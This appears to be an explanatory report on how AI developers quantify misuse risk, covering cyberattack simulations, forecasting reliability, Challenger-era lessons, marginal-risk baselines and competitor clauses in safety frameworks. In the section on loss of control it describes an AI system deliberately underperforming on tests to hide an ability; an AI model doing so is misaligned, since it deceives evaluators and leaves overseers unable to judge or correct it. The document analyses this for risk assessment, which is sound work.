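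The benchmarks also suit some steps better than others. A model that can exploit real software flaws can plausibly help a gang break into a company. It's less clear whether solving a cryptography puzzle indicates an ability to help negotiate a ransom, and the team acknowledges that the size of ransoms probably has little to do with either benchmark.

Small improvements at several steps can combine to produce a large increase in harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the chance of breaking in from 60% to 70%, of running malicious code from 50% to 60%, and of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 75%. It also raises the number of gangs from 10 to 12 and the yearly attempts per gang from 200 to 220. None of these figures rises by more than a fifth, but yearly harm almost doubles, from $102 million to $202 million.

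The team estimated that the best AI of October 2025 increased the harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. The estimated harm fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated specialists thought AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's and left out some of the very high values that had raised its average. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

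### What drives the spread

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Each round uses only one expert's views, so it doesn't combine assumptions that no single expert holds together. The team repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of results gives an indication of how wrong the estimate might be, which multiplying only the most likely values would not.

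The next table gives the results for the ransomware scenario with the best AI of October 2025, based on the simulated specialists. In each row, 5% of the simulated values were below the low figure and 5% were above the high one.

| Quantity | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% | 15% | 34 |
| Number of gangs | 4 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang | 71 | 588 | 8 |
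| Recovery cost | $0.28 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Yearly harm | $9 million | $1.7 billion | 199 |

The chance of success varies most because it combines nine uncertain steps. Among the baseline figures that the team estimated directly, the number of gangs affects the harm most. With one gang, the baseline harm would be $10 million a year, and with forty it would be about $410 million. Raising the chance of running malicious code from its low to its high estimate increases the harm only from $41 million to about $180 million. Across all nine scenarios, the team found that knowing any one of the four main quantities precisely would still leave much of the uncertainty.

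The most common simulated value for yearly harm was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline. The two figures aren't comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that AI added nothing. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the simulated results include a few very high values that raise the average well above the most common value. As a rough guide, a lognormal curve (a common shape for losses) matching the low and high figures in the table would have an average of about $450 million.

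### Severity and very large losses

The ransom figures show how a few large losses can raise an average. In a survey, the typical payment by companies of this size was $106,000. The researchers multiplied that by about five to estimate the average payment, because the average ransom demand in an earlier survey was about five times the median. If they had used the typical payment instead, their estimate of ransom losses would have been a fifth as large.

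Losses can be much more uneven than this. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very large losses are rare but common enough to make up much of the total. One simple example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

**(m ÷ x)^α**

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and α measures how quickly large losses become rare. If α is greater than 1, the average loss is α × m ÷ (α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The table assumes a smallest loss of $100,000.

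| α | Median loss | Average loss | Losses above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $141,000 | $200,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.5 | $159,000 | $300,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1.1 million | 1 in 2,000 |

A typical attack costs almost the same in each row, but the average cost in the last row is more than five times the average in the first. An analyst with records of 500 attacks would probably see no loss above $100 million in any of the three cases, and so might badly underestimate the average.

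SaferAI's method handles extreme losses poorly. For quantities like cost, the researchers fit a curve with a fixed maximum to each expert's range. This rules out absurd values, but also any disaster larger than the maximum. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total risk when losses are heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

The simulated range covers only uncertainty about average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. If the baseline figures were exactly right, there would be 128 successful attacks in an average year and between about 105 and 150 in most years, so yearly harm would stay fairly close to $102 million. As in the electricity example, a small chance of one enormous attack could have the same expected harm, and the simulated range wouldn't show the difference.

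### Probability bands instead of precise figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of dangers with less precise numbers. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods used in the 1975 reactor study and in aerospace engineering. According to Murray and colleagues, an assessor using the adapted method first asks what the AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. The assessor then uses fault trees and event trees to trace how each of these could lead to harm, and considers what could make the harm spread or grow, such as an attacker exploiting the system.

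The probability of harm is the product of three estimates:

**chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm**

The assessor places the likelihood in one of a set of broad bands, which together span several orders of magnitude. Severity has a separate scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A matrix combines the two into one of ten risk levels.

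For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, a 10% chance that someone will misuse it within a year if it does, and a 1% chance that the misuse will cause a disaster. Multiplying these gives a probability of 9 in 10,000. If the assessor's scale has a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the result falls within it, and would still do so if the chance of misuse were only 2%.

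This is useful when nobody can justify a more precise figure, and an assessor can use the same scale for very different dangers. Starting from the system might also reveal a danger with no historical precedent. However, Murray and colleagues think the approach could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They prefer to estimate each step of an attack separately, which makes it easier to see where a defence would help.

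### How AI changes an attacker's costs

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, examines the resources that cyberattacks require instead of their probability. According to Murray and colleagues, the researchers used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks, and divided each attack into stages. Experts then helped identify the bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of the attacker's total resources. Finally, the researchers measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

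Suppose an attack costs $100,000: $50,000 to find a software flaw, $30,000 to turn it into a working attack, $15,000 to move through the victim's network and $5,000 to send out the stolen files. The first three steps are bottlenecks. If AI made finding the flaw 80% cheaper, the whole attack would cost $60,000. If it made sending out the files free, the attacker would save only $5,000, so a developer should worry less about a model that is good at that step.

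A cost analysis can also detect help that doesn't affect an attack's chance of success. A state's hackers might succeed almost every time without AI, but AI could still let them attack twice as many targets for the same money. SaferAI's method would have to capture this in the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues concede that costs may be a simpler measure of how much AI helps, but point out that analysts have to convert time, money and knowledge into the same unit.

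How much a lower cost of attack increases harm depends on what limits the attacker. If the cost per attack fell from $100,000 to $60,000, an attacker who kept spending the same amount could carry out 67% more attacks, while one who was mainly worried about the police might carry out no more than before.

### Setting the results against a limit

The three approaches produce different kinds of results, so a company can't use them all in the same way.

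| Approach | Result | Comparison with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's simulation | A range for average yearly harm in dollars | Possible if the limit is on average harm from the same kind of attack |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | One of ten risk levels | Possible unless the limit falls inside a band |
| Google DeepMind's cost analysis | How much AI reduces the cost of an attack's bottlenecks | Needs a further estimate of how attackers would respond |

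A company using SaferAI's simulation would also have to divide the limit among scenarios. If a regulator allowed AI to add $1 billion a year to the harm from ransomware, and the small-gang scenario accounted for 5% of that harm, its share of the limit would be $50 million. In the earlier example, AI without safeguards added $100 million, so safeguards would have to prevent half of that. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of the simulation, reasoning that determined attackers can still get past them, so the company would need a separate estimate of how well its safeguards worked.

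Their estimates also don't include better defences, which AI may help companies build. The team thinks attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. But if companies fixed flaws in their software sooner, an attacker's chance of breaking in could fall even as AI models improved.

SaferAI's simulation can't yet show whether a model meets a limit like "less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage". That would require an estimate of how much harm varies from year to year, including extreme losses. The team advises against using its current figures to make decisions and considers them more useful for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree.

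Even an uncertain figure would make a company's safety report easier to check. If the company predicted a tenfold increase in damage and no increase occurred, outsiders could ask which of its assumptions was wrong. Google DeepMind's cost analysis shows that a developer's researchers can publish numbers about misuse, although its figures are for attackers' savings, not the probability of harm.

### Extending the method to biology and loss of control

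Murray and colleagues think their method could also work for biological weapons and for loss of control over AI, but as of December 2025 they had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

In biology, researchers have converted hypothetical results of human trials into estimates of risk. Luca Righetti did this in a 2025 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI and in joint work with John Halstead. One hypothetical result was that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The researchers estimated how much this would increase the chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. A developer could replace the hypothetical figure with one from a laboratory trial like the one in Boston, although that trial's range of uncertainty was wide.

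The history of biological attacks provides a limited check on risk estimates. If there had been no mass-casualty attack in 30 years, analysts could be 95% confident that the average rate was less than about one attack per decade. This would rule out the highest estimates, but couldn't distinguish a 1% yearly risk from a 0.01% one. There may also be fewer experts in both biology and AI than in both cybersecurity and AI.

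Loss of control is harder to fit into the method because it has no baseline. Criminals used ransomware before they had AI, but an AI system can't escape its developer's control in a world without AI. Researchers would therefore have to estimate the whole risk directly, rather than start with a historical rate and estimate how much AI changes it.

Researchers would also have to consider that the system might deliberately do badly on a test. If it hid an ability this way, many estimates would be too low at once, because the same test results are used in several steps and several risk models. Murray and colleagues expect that once the calculation includes the chance of missing such an ability, that chance will matter more than any other figure.

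## How far such estimates can be trusted

Numerical estimates have critics outside the AI companies too. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a forecaster can justify a probability only by counting similar past events, deducing it from a theory that people have reason to trust, or pointing to a good record on other questions, and that none of these works for extinction.

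They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, and don't object to companies using risk forecasts for their own decisions. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover a developer's limit on cyber damage, though some of their reasons could still apply to it.

### Past cases, theory and track records

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might change by about 20% depending on which records it uses. Nobody has comparable records for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

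This objection is much weaker for ordinary cybercrime. Criminals attack companies every day, and victims, insurers and police record some of the losses. AI could make last year's losses a poor guide to next year's, but analysts would find out fairly quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss asteroid impacts as an exception, where theory can support a risk estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate from these how often much larger asteroids will strike. No such theory connects progress in AI to loss of control. Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. Analysts can split an attack into steps and test several of them on simulated networks, but small losses predict large ones less reliably than small asteroid impacts predict large ones, because attackers choose their targets and defenders respond.

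A good general forecasting record is almost no evidence that someone estimates rare dangers well. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never reports less than 1%. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, the second forecaster's estimate is 10,000 times too high. But she overestimates only about one event in a hundred, and each overestimate barely affects her score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

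This calculation assumes that the forecasters answer a mixture of questions. If they forecast many rare events of the same kind, exaggeration can be detected much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 similar companies a 1% chance of a ransomware attack this year. If her figure is right and the attacks are independent, the chance that none of them is attacked is only about 5%. A year without any attacks would therefore be good evidence that her figure is too high.

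| | Ordinary ransomware losses | A deliberate epidemic | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Many every year | Almost none | None |
| Theory | Testers can check several steps | Testers can check laboratory steps, but not the number of attackers | No agreed theory |
| Time needed to score forecasts | About a year | Decades | Nobody would be left to score a correct one |

The harm in SaferAI's example, a single cyberattack costing $500 million, falls between the first two columns. Analysts have a few past cases to learn from, but they would need many years to find out whether a 1% forecast was right.

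Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and they don't think a guess is good enough. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. These are fair questions, because nobody can show that the risk is low without being able to estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a reasonable principle for governments, but a company can't use it to decide whether to release its own model.

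### Specialists and superforecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that forecasts of extinction are unreliable comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the tournament had 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Over several months, participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

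The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

The groups were much closer on catastrophes caused by natural diseases. Williams gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for specialists in biological risk. The specialists were generally more worried than the superforecasters about other biological catastrophes. People have long experience of natural epidemics, so this pattern supports the view that estimates diverge most where people have little experience.

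If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, because earlier research found that specialists forecast less accurately than trained generalists. But they suspect both groups' estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

### Biological forecasts that can be checked

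Some forecasts about AI and biology can already be checked against events. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a research review, found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities.

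| Assumption | Median specialist's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row include keeping the models' weights private and preventing users from bypassing refusals, so no single company could achieve the whole reduction.

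A high test score led to a slightly higher estimate than the ability to make a virus did, which is odd because that ability is much closer to the harm. The difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to take the exact figures too seriously.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. By April 2025, months after the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. Those participants were therefore wrong by at least five years about an ability that the median specialist thought would make an epidemic five times as likely.

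A later survey, which accompanied the Boston laboratory trial, did not show the same increase in risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity specialists and virologists after o3 had passed the test. The respondents' median estimate of the risk of an epidemic in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys questioned different groups, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the comparison is rough. But a company that relied on the first survey would have put the risk at 1.5%, five times the estimate from the second.

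Parry and colleagues also asked for predictions about the trial, in which about 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% for that group and the median virologist 40%, although the samples were too small to rank the two sets of forecasters with confidence. Forecasters had expected AI to take much longer than it did to do well on a virology test, but they had also expected it to help novices more than it did. A company can't correct for both errors by raising every estimate or by lowering every estimate.

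Learning the trial's results changed most people's estimates of epidemic risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. This range narrowed in the second round, but participants had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so they may have moved towards the group without becoming more accurate.

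### The incentive to estimate low

A company bound by a risk limit has a reason to estimate low, because it can then release its model sooner and spend less on safeguards. It can reach a low estimate without lying, by making small reductions to many inputs. The ransomware estimate described earlier, for example, is the product of twelve figures. If an analyst lowered each by a tenth, the estimated harm would fall from $102 million a year to about $29 million, and a reviewer would find it hard to object to any single change.

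Managers and engineers gave very different estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk. The shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

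NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk of an accident had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of one within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000, compared with 22% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The accident was therefore strong evidence for the engineers' figure. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

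Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The independent engineer gave the highest estimate, as one would expect if responsibility for a project makes people optimistic. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' low figures, either of which could also apply to an AI company. The managers might have wanted to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding, or they might have believed the figures because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

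NASA also weakened its safety criteria over time. One early rule allowed an engine part to run for a certain time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failing. When turbine blades cracked, officials dropped the factor of two and set the limit at the shortest running time after which inspectors had found cracks. Later some argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke completely. An AI company could similarly weaken a limit without changing the number, for example by deciding that bypassing a safeguard counts as a failure only if harm follows.

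The Challenger accident is a poor argument against numerical estimates in general. NASA officials justified their confidence partly by saying that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The range safety officer had instead counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) concludes that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident. After the accident, the National Research Council told NASA to use more quantitative methods, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

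Better estimates don't make a system safer unless people act on them. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used three decades of flight experience to recalculate the space shuttle's risk at different dates. The risk eventually fell by almost a factor of ten, but it hardly fell during the first 25 flights. The large reductions came after accidents exposed the main causes of danger.

### Making estimates harder to bias

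One remedy is to have outsiders make or check the estimates. After Challenger, a National Research Council panel audited NASA's risk assessment and reported directly to the agency's head, so its findings did not have to go through the managers whose judgment was in question. Feynman also found a good example inside NASA, where a separate group tested the shuttle's software as a demanding customer would and treated any error it found as serious. An AI company could give a similar group the job of finding estimates that are too low. Outsiders may still be biased, though, especially if they depend on the company for fees or future access.

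Splitting a question into parts lets different specialists estimate what they know best. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) divides the risk of an epidemic started by an individual or a very small group into six quantities, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try and how often an attack would start an epidemic. Biologists can then estimate laboratory skills and terrorism researchers can estimate intent, so an AI company would not have to choose its own figure for the number of terrorists.

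Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. The table shows the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, with 90% ranges in brackets. The second column assumes that AI helps with making influenza virus, as described earlier, and with planning an attack, and that there are no further safeguards.

| | Without these AI abilities | With them |
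|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The agreement is encouraging, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis, which may have influenced them. Splitting a question into parts doesn't guarantee agreement. Righetti notes that researchers using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

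Publishing the reasoning behind an estimate helps outsiders find biased assumptions. Righetti's model is online, and readers can change its figures to see how the result changes. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence.

Forecasts also have to be clear enough to score. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Whether one happened depends partly on whether the chlorine bombs insurgents used in Iraq in 2007 count as chemical attacks. A company could make its record easier to check by forecasting outcomes it will soon know, such as how many users will get past a filter in the next three months. If the true numbers were regularly higher than its forecasts, outsiders would have a reason to distrust its estimates of rarer harms.

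### Acting on a range of estimates

Because some of the same unknowns affect both of Righetti's estimates, the overlap between their ranges doesn't mean AI might make no difference. For example, if an attack were only half as likely to start an epidemic as he assumes, both estimates would fall by half, and the risk with AI would still be about seven times the risk without it. Estimates like these can therefore be more reliable for comparing two situations than for judging whether the risk in either is within a limit.

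Whether an estimated risk falls below a company's limit can depend on which figure in the range the company uses. In Righetti's case with AI, the median is 1.0%, the top of the range is 13%, and the average is about 3.4% if the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve. A company with a 2% limit could release the model if it used the median, but not if it used the average or the top of the range.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on catastrophe from out-of-control AI, Bates argues that averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude, because the true risk is probably lower than the average. This is a good reason to show the whole range. But a company that wants to limit expected harm still needs the average, since the unlikely high values account for much of that harm. A company should choose which measure to use before it sees the results.

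Using the top of the range provides a safety margin only if the company doesn't later use that margin to excuse warning signs. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals on the space shuttle's rockets to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that nobody fully understood the design. Similarly, an AI company should reconsider its estimate if its monitoring system misses attacks it was expected to catch, even if no harm resulted.

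A company could also set its limits to the nearest power of ten, like the probability bands described earlier. It then wouldn't need to decide whether Righetti's 1.0% or his reviewers' 0.6% is more accurate, since both are far above a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Precaution goes further and allows a company to act without an agreed probability. It needs some limit on how much a company should give up, because otherwise a large enough imagined harm could justify any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

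### Decisions that survive a tenfold error

A company can test a decision by asking whether it would change if the estimate were ten times too high or too low. Righetti's figures imply that AI with the abilities he describes would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.85 percentage points. If the limit on added risk were 0.01 percentage points, the company should not release such a model without safeguards, even if the true increase were only 0.085 points. If the limit were 0.5 points, a tenfold overestimate would reverse the decision, because the true increase would be below the limit.

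The same check works for costs. Righetti values the added harm at about $100 billion a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, safeguards removed about 90% of the increase in risk. The example below assumes that each measure does the same, and the costs of the measures are invented.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Worthwhile if the harm is $10 billion? | If it is $100 billion? | If it is $1 trillion? |
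|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on models and screening of DNA orders | $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding several companies' best models | $50 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halting all frontier development | $2 trillion | No | No | No |

The first and last decisions would be the same even if the estimate were ten times too high or too low, at least if this is the only danger that counts. An error of that size could change the decision on withholding the models, so the companies would need better evidence or a less costly measure, such as giving access only to vetted biologists. Errors can also be much larger, as when NASA's managers were wrong by a factor of around a thousand. If Righetti's figure were that much too high, even the filters and screening would cost more than the harm they prevented.

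The wide margins that Raman and colleagues recommend for models with published weights make sense, because a company that overestimates the risk can still publish later, while one that underestimates it can't recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor use restrictions on open models as an example of a sacrifice that governments would struggle to justify with speculative risks. A company doesn't have to convince people who disagree about the risk before keeping its own weights private, but a government would have to convince them before requiring every company to do the same.

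## Total risk or added risk

Even with a reliable estimate of a model's risk, a company would have to decide whether its limit applies to total risk or added risk before it could tell whether the model is within that limit. A limit on *total* risk covers every attack of a given kind, including those that criminals would have carried out without AI. A limit on *added* risk, or marginal risk, covers only the increase above a baseline.

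Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI generally favour added risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that a company can often compare two situations without knowing the probability of disaster in either. Koessler and colleagues recommend the same measure for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. For loss of control over an AI system, the added risk compared with a world without AI is the total risk.

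Koessler and colleagues add that a limit should state the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from sharks. If heart attacks killed 100,000 people a year and sharks killed ten, a 5% increase would mean 5,000 more deaths a year from heart attacks and one more every two years from sharks.

### Four baselines

A developer can measure added risk relative to a world without AI, a fixed past date, its own previous model or the models its rivals have released. Suppose a company is allowed to add at most $100 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks, and that this damage would reach $350 million a year after it released a new model. The second column of the table gives the expected damage if attackers had nothing better than the tools listed in the first column. The figures are invented.

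| Baseline | Yearly damage at the baseline | Added by the new model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $200 million | $150 million | No |
| Tools available in 2023 | $220 million | $130 million | No |
| The developer's previous model | $290 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Rivals' released models | $330 million | $20 million | Yes |

The choice of baseline alone could therefore determine whether the company can release the model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call a baseline "pre-AI" if it excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" if it includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers do not consistently specify which kind they use.

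Some thresholds use a baseline from a specific year. OpenAI compares a model's help with AI research to what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for help with new biological weapons. Microsoft's 2025 framework instead includes in its baseline the open-weight models available at the time of the assessment. Amazon's framework refers to "existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other companies' models. The British government's AI Security Institute used a developer's previous model as the baseline when it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

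Meta's 2025 framework shows how a dangerous model can fall below a threshold when its risk is measured against a post-AI baseline. A model met Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If Meta and another company each had a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would be essential, so Meta's would not meet the threshold. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applied this test.

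### How small increases accumulate

Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk left by the previous one. The table starts from a risk of 100 and shows five releases that each add exactly 10%.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
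| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

If a company lets each model add up to 10% to the previous model's risk, five releases at that limit raise total risk by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), and eight more than double it. If the company measured from the starting point instead, the second model would exceed the limit. To keep all five within 10% of the starting point, each could add only about 1.9%.

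Stating the limit as an amount slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If each model could add 10 units, the total would still reach 150 after five releases. Competition speeds up the growth. Under a percentage limit, if five companies each released one model a year and measured from the latest model on the market, the total would reach 161 within a year. The example assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases, but better defences might.

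Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that the industry's use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes too high.

A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulation, but it becomes harder to use over time. Researchers may struggle to find trial participants who have learned nothing from newer AI tools. The comparison also doesn't measure how much good a company would do by holding back a model when equally capable ones are already available.

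A company can report both the total risk and the risk it adds. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds relatively little to the industry's total. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

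### The European transport rule

GAMAB, a well-known rule in European transport regulation, is stricter than a 10% allowance. Its name comes from the French for "globally at least as good", and Williams and colleagues cite a description of it under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If five successive railway systems followed this rule, the risk would stay at 100 or fall, and any improvement would become the standard for the next system.

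The rule protects people less if a system that breaks it can become the new baseline. Suppose one AI developer releases a model that raises the risk from 100 to 150. If other developers treat that model as the state of the art, they can release equally dangerous models and say they have added no risk. If the baseline were instead a world without AI, the rule would forbid any model that added risk.

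AI developers also tend to add new models to those already in use, whereas a new train often replaces an old one. A new model that is no more dangerous than an existing one can therefore still increase the total number of accidents.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it could lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find a closer parallel in biological research, where another laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already work with it, but those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight.

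### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models. OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

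- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk", would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026, before it began rewriting its safety framework, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

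The condition about staying more protective should stop companies from repeatedly undercutting one another, but it still lets them weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the least protective company. If five companies' safeguards stopped 95% of misuse and a sixth company's stopped 40%, the five could drop to 45% and remain more protective. Preventing this would depend on the first condition and on the five companies' own judgment of what counts as a meaningful increase.

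Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions about safeguards, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI can therefore rate a model High by comparing it with the tools of 2021, then consider rivals' latest models when judging its safeguards. The framework attaches none of the three conditions to this second step.

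Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if its capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's score on risk tolerance for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

Anthropic has changed its position several times. In 2023 its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

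Anthropic's earlier policy set a general requirement, with an exception for when competitors were careless. In 2026 the company reversed this structure, and an appendix to the current policy lists the situations in which it commits to act.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay as needed while it still believes it has a significant lead |
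| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
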